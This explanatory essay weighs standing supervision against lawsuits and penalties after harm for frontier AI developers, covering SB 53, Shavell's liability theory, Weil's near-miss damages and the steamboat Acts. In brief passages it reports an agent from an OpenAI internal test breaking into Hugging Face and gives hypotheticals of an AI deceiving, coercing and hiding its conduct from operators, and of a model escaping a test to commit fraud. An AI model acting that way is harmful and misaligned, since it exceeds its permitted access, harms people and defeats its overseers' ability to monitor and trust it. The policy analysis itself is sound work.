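# Continuous Supervision or Enforcement After Harm for Frontier AI Developers

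## Two ways of overseeing a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. A government has two basic ways to oversee such a company. It can set up a standing regulator, a permanent public body with authority over named companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has this kind of authority over American nuclear power plants. The government can instead leave the company alone until something goes wrong, then rely on courts, attorneys general and enforcement agencies to hold it accountable. Most countries combine the two in most industries, but the mix for AI is still unsettled.

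### The basic terms

Statutes need a more precise definition than "most capable". California wrote one into SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at these companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

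Supervision combines access to non-public company information with discretion over when and how to intervene. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces the practice to banking, where officials read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and can require changes before any loss occurs. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies.

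Enforcement after harm means lawsuits, investigations and penalties that begin once an injury or violation is discovered. For example, a family might sue a carmaker over failed brakes, or an attorney general might investigate a misleading advertisement.

SB 53 requires both public disclosure and confidential reporting. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk on its website. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. That summary is exempt from the state's public-records law. The division between public and confidential information was negotiated. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that moved the internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential reporting.

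"Internal use" here means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Most writers call this internal deployment. An example is a developer using an unreleased model to work on the training code for its successor.

### What supervision is not

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before acting. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, comes close to this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, or 60 with an extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. A supervisor may have no such veto, while a licensing body may not keep track of a product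 after approving it. Supervision and licensing can be combined. Wills proposes legislation that would forbid companies to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submit to supervision, so that a licence is how companies come under supervision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which set out an early agenda for the field, listed a supervisory authority and a licensing regime as alternative ways of securing compliance.

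Supervision also differs from inspection against fixed rules. A fire inspector checks a building against a code, and if the exits are wide enough the building passes, even if the inspector suspects a danger that the code omits. A supervisor could act on that suspicion. Wills considers this flexibility the main attraction of supervision, but concedes that it may leave companies unsure in advance what they must do to comply.

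Some disclosure statutes give no agency the job of supervising compliance. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law specifies neither an enforcement procedure nor a penalty. However, the law firm Perkins Coie notes that, according to a legislative committee's analysis, the law was expected to be enforced through California's unfair competition law. That would still mean a lawsuit after a violation, and no official would be responsible for reading what the companies post. SB 53 goes a step further by having a named office receive reports and review those about serious incidents, but even that approach is "very light-touch", according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

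### Before or after, continuous or case by case

Whether oversight comes before or after harm is a separate question from whether it is continuous or case by case, though the two are easy to confuse. Familiar institutions combine them differently.

| Institution | Before or after harm | Continuous or case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Before | Case by case, one product at a time |
| Bank examiners | Before | Continuous |
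| Negligence suit | After | Case by case |
| Consumer-protection investigation | After a suspected violation, sometimes before anyone is hurt | Case by case, though a settlement can bring years of reporting |

Continuity is also a matter of degree. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes a range from examinations tied to a single event, such as a new product, to the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks file. More frequent oversight is not necessarily more thorough. FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US securities brokers, uses algorithms to screen automated reports of every transaction in US securities markets. This is about as continuous as oversight gets, but it works only on standardised data and will miss what an examiner might learn by asking a manager a difficult question.

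Whether continuous supervision suits an industry depends on how quickly a safe product can become dangerous. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare drugs with banks. Little that a drug manufacturer does after shipping pills can make them riskier, whereas a bank can make a sound product hazardous overnight by mismanaging itself. They group AI with the banks because a developer keeps running and modifying a deployed system while other people keep finding new ways to attack it. If they are right, even a strict review at release will miss dangers that arise afterward.

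### Why the question arises for these companies

Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States, while *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number at three to six. Assigning a team of officials to each developer looks affordable compared with doing the same for the country's 54 nuclear power plants.

The developers also know far more about their models than any government does. This is a reason to give a regulator access, as is often argued, but also a reason that regulation may fall short. The economist Steven Shavell formally compared the two arrangements in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) and found that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator lacks perfect information. Supervisors can narrow the information gap by asking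 questions, but whether they can narrow it enough is an empirical matter.

Much of the risk can arise before release. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check on finished products would have come too late to prevent the breach, which began inside an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

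Finally, some of the feared harms could be too large for anyone to compensate. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large developer might well survive a $1 billion judgment. The argument is stronger for losses far above that, where the company would be unable to pay for the full harm ("judgment-proof") and the prospect of a lawsuit would therefore deter it too little. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation, along with the gap in knowledge, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative cost.

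### Companies, models or uses

Someone persuaded by all this still has to decide what the law should apply to. It could cover models above some technical threshold, particular uses of AI, or the companies themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it should cover the companies.

Their case against model thresholds starts with SB 1047, a Californian bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations and that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, whose answers improved with the computing power used on each question as well as in training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training computation is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include generating synthetic training data or a failed run that engineers restart from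 a checkpoint. SB 53's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. A law could instead apply to any model with a demonstrated dangerous property, but developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

Their more basic complaint is that some dangers are not properties of any single model. For example, a foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret, an employee could sabotage safety-critical systems, or management could quietly abolish an internal safeguard. If a developer sets a model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends on the other systems and people the developer has connected to it.

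Rules on uses, in their view, cover too many people and still miss the main risk. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might plausibly have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But users of a model that had learned during training to deceive would have little chance of noticing.

So Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on the firm, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They consider two objections. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and with so few firms the split would be easy to notice. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to developers that spend less than the threshold,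 the rule will not reach them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

The argument for treating these companies as a class seems sound to other drafters as well. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover only firms that train very large models and also pass a test of AI revenue or research spending. But this argument is about whom to regulate, so a supporter of lawsuits could accept nearly all of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that their approach is compatible with anything from a bare duty to disclose to nuclear-style inspections, and that they may disagree with each other about how far to go.

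### The case for waiting

The gravest harms used to justify early oversight have not happened. Wills, who favours supervision, calls the most serious risks "currently speculative". Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. That record is short and limited to what the companies chose or had to reveal, but a sceptic can fairly cite it. A supervisor has to act on a forecast, without a court's advantage of ruling on an injury that somebody has suffered.

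There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, and banks calculate how much they might lose on their holdings. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that frontier AI has no equivalent, and concludes that flexible supervision is therefore better than rigid rules. One could as easily conclude that officials with wide discretion and no agreed measure of safety will act on hunches.

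Early control may also lock in the wrong practices. For example, the industry changed its methods within months of lawmakers settling on the computing threshold. A supervisor could make the same mistake less visibly. If officials in 2024 had pressed every developer to concentrate its safety testing just before public release, as was then normal, they would have entrenched a practice that neglects internal deployment.

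Wills replies that supervision lets a government watch and build expertise while it holds off on rigid rules. This works only if supervisors who find nothing alarming leave the companies alone, and he lists expanding mandates and overzealous officials among the dangers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should supervise only where no other form of regulation can do the job, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions, but a sceptic could accept the conditions and dispute that it meets the first.

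### Where things stand

As of December 2026, the European Union has a regulator with powers over frontier AI developers, the European Commission's AI Office. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The United States has no federal equivalent, only a voluntary testing framework under a presidential order of June, state laws such as SB 53, and a set of competing bills. The Democratic co-author of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats have won both houses of Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

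Formal powers do not guarantee that a regulator will learn of dangers early. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, acknowledged in November that Brussels had learned of some AI incidents from the press, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026). The choice between a standing regulator and enforcement after harm therefore depends on who learns of a danger, how soon, what they can do about it, and at what cost.

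## How penalties after harm are meant to deter, and where they fail

Lawsuits and fines follow an injury, but much of their purpose is to prevent future ones. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on avoiding it. Anthropic took this view in 2024, when it opposed parts of California's SB 1047. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil quotes a letter in which the company supported a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement".

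### From injury to precaution

Deterrence depends on a series of steps. Someone suffers harm, notices it, and traces it to a developer. They, or a public official, prove whatever the law requires, usually that the developer was at fault, and the developer pays. Other developers anticipate this and take more care. Weakness at any step reduces the incentive. If victims trace only half of the injuries and win only half of the resulting cases, a company can expect to pay for a quarter of the harm it does.

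Enforcement after harm works best when both the victim and the source of the harm are obvious. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes Megan Garcia's suit against Google and Character.AI, which runs a chatbot platform. Her son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after becoming deeply attached to one of the platform's chatbots. She alleged negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead. It accepted that a company releasing such a chatbot could owe its users a duty of care, and that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design.

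At that stage, a court takes the plaintiff's account as true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide whether the chatbot caused the death. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) places the case in the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models, along with *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in 2025. Courts have begun to say who owes a duty, but the Garcia case gives them little guidance on causation.

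For other harms, deterrence would fail at a much earlier step. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model for anyone to download. Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed product injures someone. Meta's release raised the risk, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

### Who can bring a case, and what they must prove

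Most cases would be tort suits by private plaintiffs, under the mainly state-level law of wrongful injury. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. When the injury is physical, duty is easier to prove than the other two elements. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them. The duty is more limited for emotional or reputational injury.

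Fault is harder to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to equally careless competitors. Weil is less confident that courts would hold developers liable. He points out that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but never whether the trip was worth the risk. If OpenAI did all the standard testing before releasing a model, and a criminal then got around the safeguards to run an enormous scam, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

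The company also holds the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, courts should let the case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness, as they already do for some malfunctioning products.

Software companies have long had a good deal of protection from liability in practice. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball attributes this to three things: an intangible product is hard to tie to a physical injury, developers have no settled standard of care, and users agree by contract to accept software as it is. He thinks this protection is weakening, and cites the litigation against Snap, in which plaintiffs linked car crashes to a filter that displayed the user's speed.

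State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a victim to hire a lawyer, usually under a state consumer-protection law. In many states they need only show an unfair or deceptive practice, without proving that it injured a particular person, and courts can impose a penalty for each violation.

The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power nationally under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Commission must show a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It could easily prove this against a developer that advertised safety tests it had never run. To prove unfairness, the Commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits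 to consumers or competition. If a model contributed to a disaster but its developer had misled nobody, the Commission would have to rely on unfairness and weigh the injury against all the model's benefits.

Because likely injury is enough, the Commission can act before anyone suffers harm. But its sanctions for a first offence are weak. It can order a company to change its practices, but it generally cannot fine the company under Section 5 alone until the company breaks that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the Commission's main way of recovering money for consumers in federal court. An order to stop does little to deter a company that was already prepared to stop once somebody noticed.

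### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell's work gives a way to measure how much these weak links matter. Suppose a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it bears this full sum and chooses the best level of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that negligence can lead to the same result. If courts set the required standard at the best level of care, a company that meets it pays nothing for accidents, and meeting it costs less than falling short.

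This deterrent fails when the company expects to pay less than h. A company with assets w and a probability q of being held liable will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, w). Shavell's formal model of 1984 shows that liability falls short because companies may lack the assets to pay or may escape liability, while regulation falls short because regulators lack information, so either could be better. His companion article of the same year compares the two on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping suit and administrative cost. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly handle ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct control.

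The strongest argument for liability is that frontier developers who must pay for harm have a reason to use what they know about their models, and nobody in government needs to know as much. This is fully true only of strict liability, under which a court has to establish only the harm and its cause. To apply a negligence standard correctly, a court must also work out the best level of care and what the company actually did. Strict liability would probably require a change in the law, since negligence is, according to Weil, the only route clearly available against AI developers under current law.

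Negligence liability also fails to limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. A careful driver is not negligent for driving twice as far. Shavell cites research and development as an example of what courts would struggle to include in a standard of care. A developer that took every customary precaution could train ten dangerous models instead of one without being liable for the added risk.

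A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can compensate the victims of most accidents, but not, in Weil's example, the families of a million dead. Once the harm exceeds everything the company has, any further harm costs it nothing more. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, and notes that it leads companies to take too little care and to do too much of the dangerous activity. The problem arises at far lower levels of harm for a small start-up than for a very large company.

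A developer's chance of escaping suit varies even more. Garcia knew which company to sue, but a bank that lost money to an AI-assisted intrusion might never learn which model the attackers used, or even that they used one. Developers may also escape suit for small injuries to many people. Shavell describes a case in which a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it with certainty, but the company does not take it because the harm to the victim is less than the cost of suing, so nobody sues.

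It is harder to say which approach has lower administrative costs. The legal system spends nothing on a case until harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay salaries every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that litigation costs a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a well-staffed regulator would cost little compared with the harms at issue, so administrative cost probably should not decide between the two approaches.

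### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how a company's wealth and its chance of being held liable interact. Suppose that spending $60 million on precautions would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall by $150 million (1.5% of $10 billion), so the precautions are well worth their cost. Under strict liability, a company compares the $60 million with the liability payments it expects to avoid.

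| Company's assets | Harm | Chance of liability | Social gain from care | Company's gain from care | Does it spend the $60m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $10bn | 50% | $150m | $15m | No |
| $500bn | $10bn | 50% | $150m | $75m | Yes |
| $500bn | $10bn | 30% | $150m | $45m | No |
| $500bn | $5tn | 50% | $750m | $37.5m | No |

The smaller company cannot lose more than $2 billion, so it values the precaution at 1.5% × 50% × $2 billion, or $15 million. Even if it were certain to be held liable, that value would rise only to $30 million. The larger company takes care as long as its chance of liability is above 40%. Below that, courts could restore the incentive with Shavell's formula, which sets damages at the harm divided by the probability of liability. At a 30% chance of liability, the award would be about $33 billion, which a company with $500 billion could pay.

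Larger awards cannot solve the problem in the last row, where the same $60 million precaution reduces the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. That reduction is worth $750 million to society. But the company can lose only its $500 billion, a tenth of the harm, so it would value the precaution at $75 million even if liability were certain. It would pay for this precaution but refuse a $100 million one that was worth just as much to society.

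If courts never made mistakes, a negligence rule would do somewhat better against the $10 billion disaster. A careful company would owe nothing, so taking care would save the larger company its whole expected liability. That liability is $100 million at a 50% chance, and at 30% it is $60 million, exactly the cost of care. The figures also leave out the customers a company might lose after a disaster, and that most managers would rather not cause one. Those motives matter, but they would exist under a regulator too.

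### The case for relying on lawsuits

Supporters of liability can accept this arithmetic and still prefer liability to continuous supervision. The people with the best information would decide how much to spend on safety, and no official would have to predict which danger will materialise. Weil adds that regulators are good at making companies adopt established practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A company that must pay for harm regardless of the precautions it took has a reason to look for better ones. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about Europe, that if liability were the main tool, companies would need to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach of the law.

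Lawsuits are also hard for an industry to capture. A regulator may come to serve the companies it meets every week, but plaintiffs' lawyers earn their money by winning, and judges and jurors change from case to case. Companies can still lobby the legislature for protection from lawsuits. In 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products, and the Price-Anderson Act has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957. AI developers with enough influence to capture a regulator might well have enough to obtain similar protection.

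### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or stop the courts from functioning. He would have courts charge companies for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation when a system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

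Two billion dollars is probably too little by Weil's own logic. Developers decide whether to deploy before they know whether a near miss will occur. If only one such deployment in ten led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the company would expect to pay $200 million per deployment on average, and Shavell's formula would give a total award of $20 billion.

Whether punitive damages can deter a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how often near misses occur. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten they would be unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. For the $5 trillion catastrophe above, with a 50% chance of liability for each near miss, the awards would need to be $10 billion each if there were 1,000 near misses, which the larger company could pay,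 and $1 trillion each if there were ten. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to consider approving models before release, as they do with drugs.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding them, and Weil admits that plaintiffs could seldom prove either. His award is also 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of 145 times the compensation and indicated that few awards above single-digit multiples would satisfy due process. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

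Someone must also estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed, while a regulator must decide earlier and with less evidence. This is a fair point, but his scheme depends more on a precise estimate than supervision does. A supervisor can require a safeguard on a rough judgement that the danger is serious, but a jury that settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the damages from $2 billion to $200 million.

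Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without doing much about the large ones. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk. The jury would then have to estimate that correlation as well.

### Insurance

Insurance could make companies pay for risk before any harm occurs. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could not deploy its system unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. He admits that this is partly regulation. Officials would have to estimate the most harm each model could do, so the scheme loses some of the advantage of not needing official forecasts.

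Insurers would also need to know how careful the companies are. In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can observe a company's care charges a premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)h, so the company saves money by being careful. An insurer that cannot observe care will typically sell only partial cover, because a fully insured company would have little reason to be careful. Even with partial cover, the company takes less care than it should. An AI insurer would thus want much the same inside information as a bank supervisor. It would also have to price catastrophic risk, and Ball wrote in 2025 that there were hardly any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk.

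Some insurers might refuse to provide cover. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that by the 1980s uncertainty about tort liability had left vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities struggling to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, treat the availability of insurance as relevant to how much liability it is reasonable to impose. Dropping liability and relying on insurance would not solve the problem, because a company that would owe nothing for an accident has little reason to buy cover. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned that insurance probably will not work without liability.

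### Ball's objections, and some replies

Ball accepts liability for a developer's own accidents. He thinks OpenAI should probably face a lawsuit if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people online. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test, is close to his example. He objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model to hurt someone else. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as phone service. Liability normally covers only harms the defendant could reasonably foresee. But people use intelligence for everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that the maker of an intelligent system could not have foreseen.

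The comparison with telephones is imperfect because AI developers train their models to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use them. Ball himself includes such monitoring among the safeguards for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence suits AI because it lets courts consider the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Under that standard, a developer would pay for unreasonable carelessness, not for everything its customers do. Ball's objection is stronger against strict liability. Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits of AI directly instead of letting developers leave their risks to others.

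Ball also worries that plaintiffs will sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used it and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would be especially exposed, because a plaintiff could always argue that a closed model would have been safer.

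Ball's complaint about juries is stronger. Judges and jurors without technical expertise would set the first detailed standards for AI development, in whichever cases happened to arise. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they create no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) discusses a related objection from Kevin Frazier, that AI norms are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law.

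Weil would have legislatures write the liability rules in advance. He also notes that under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like, the question they are least able to answer. This would remove some of the uncertainty, though the punitive damages he proposes would restore much of it. Abraham and Sharkey would apply different rules to different kinds of AI harm, which may be more accurate but would make a developer's liability harder to predict.

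Liability is also an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball reports that they receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Shavell considers ordinary insurance a much cheaper way to compensate people, and thinks that liability has to be justified largely by its deterrence of harm. Ball doubts that it deters the gravest risks, because he believes managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. The $5 trillion example suggests that even a manager who thought carefully about these losses would spend too little on preventing them.

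Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but raises a problem that he thinks no change in the liability rules could adequately fix. A developer that investigates a danger may be producing evidence for a future plaintiff, while one that never looks can say it did not know. Weil's scheme could make the problem worse, because a jury could use an internal memo putting the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% to help calculate the punitive damages. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to find out less and to disclose less of what they find. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral experts urgently need the power to ensure that developers investigate these risks properly.

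## Why earlier industries moved from lawsuits to inspectors and commissions

American legislators encountered most of these weaknesses of liability in the nineteenth century, with steamboats, railroads and then industrial trusts. Each time, they continued to allow lawsuits and added a public body that could ask questions before anyone sued. The powers of these bodies varied widely. Steamboat inspectors could refuse a boat the certificate it needed to carry passengers, while Massachusetts railroad commissioners could do little more than publish a report.

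### Steamboats

High-pressure boilers made river travel fast and cheap, but they sometimes exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Many people thought owners would be careful without a law. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce recorded the argument that owners would take every measure to protect the public, because neglect would also harm their own interests.

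By then Congress had already tried to strengthen liability. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act that July. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced manslaughter charges. Section 13 treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so in *Porée v. Cannon*, a suit for damages after an explosion, the court put the burden of proof on the defendant. Few steamboat victims sued even with this advantage, which plaintiffs against AI developers lack. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to owners who were too poor to pay (the judgment-proof problem).

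The 1838 Act also required boiler inspections every six months, which worked no better. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in making engines or boilers. That ruled out many of the people who understood them. The law gave no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. The boat owner paid $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job, so an inspector who failed too many boats could expect less work.

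Disasters continued, and according to Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The Steamboat Act of August 1852 replaced the inspector's impression with a test. Once a year, inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure, which for a high-pressure boiler meant one and a half times its working pressure. A new boiler of the standard size could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165. The Act also specified the thickness of the iron and the number of pumps and lifeboats, and it required a safety valve that inspectors could put beyond the crew's reach.

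The law also gave inspectors a salary from the Treasury. Owners paid fixed fees to the customs office, and an inspector who took any other payment lost the job. Engineers and pilots now needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. Inspectors could summon witnesses and question them under oath. Engineers, pilots and mates had to point out defects to inspectors and report dangerous accidents, and an engineer or pilot who kept quiet could lose his licence. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to write rules. They also collected expert evidence on why boilers exploded so that the Treasury could recommend further laws to Congress.

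The Act kept liability and tied it to the inspections. An owner who ignored a written notice of a defect was liable for any harm the defect did to passengers, so the inspectors were producing the evidence of fault that plaintiffs had lacked. If the pilot or engineer of a river steamer warned that it was unsafe to continue and the captain did so anyway, later care did not excuse him or the owner. Langlois and colleagues report that the 1852 law dropped the old presumption of negligence at the owners' urging, although its text repeals only earlier provisions that conflicted with it.

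### Did the 1852 Act work?

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year, so we can compare risk as traffic grew. The table shows averages of their annual rates.

| Period | Federal law | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None for most of the period | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 Act | 9 | 88 |
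| 1853–1860 | 1852 Act | 2 | 28 |

The improvement in these averages after each Act can't all be credited to the Acts, because boilers were getting safer throughout as builders improved their designs and crews learned how to run them. After allowing for that trend, the age of the fleet and crowding, the economists found no significant effect from the 1838 Act, but they did find one from the 1852 Act, with explosions about 65% below what the trend would have produced. For 1853, they projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles without the Act, against an actual 2.2. The gap had narrowed by 1860, when they projected 3.7 and the actual rate was again 2.2.

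The paper is a first draft based on 36 annual observations, and other things changed at about the same time. A new pump kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising experiments by the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia that had blown up test boilers. Still, the break in the data fits 1852 better than any other year the economists tried, and they think the pressure test was probably the main reason.

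Historians differ over how much credit the government deserves. John Burke wrote in 1966 that the unregulated system had failed and that a public outcry, backed by scientists and engineers, eventually overcame faith in owners' self-interest. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the earlier system was failing, and suggest that federally funded research may have improved safety more than the rules did. Jerry Mashaw, in *Creating the Administrative Constitution* (2012), focuses on the institution, a board of experts that wrote rules, issued licences and decided individual cases much as a modern safety agency does. These explanations are compatible, since the pressure test would have done little good if the inspector lived on $5 fees.

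Experts could also pick the wrong remedy. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts a dispute over a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced to the boats and working engineers resisted.

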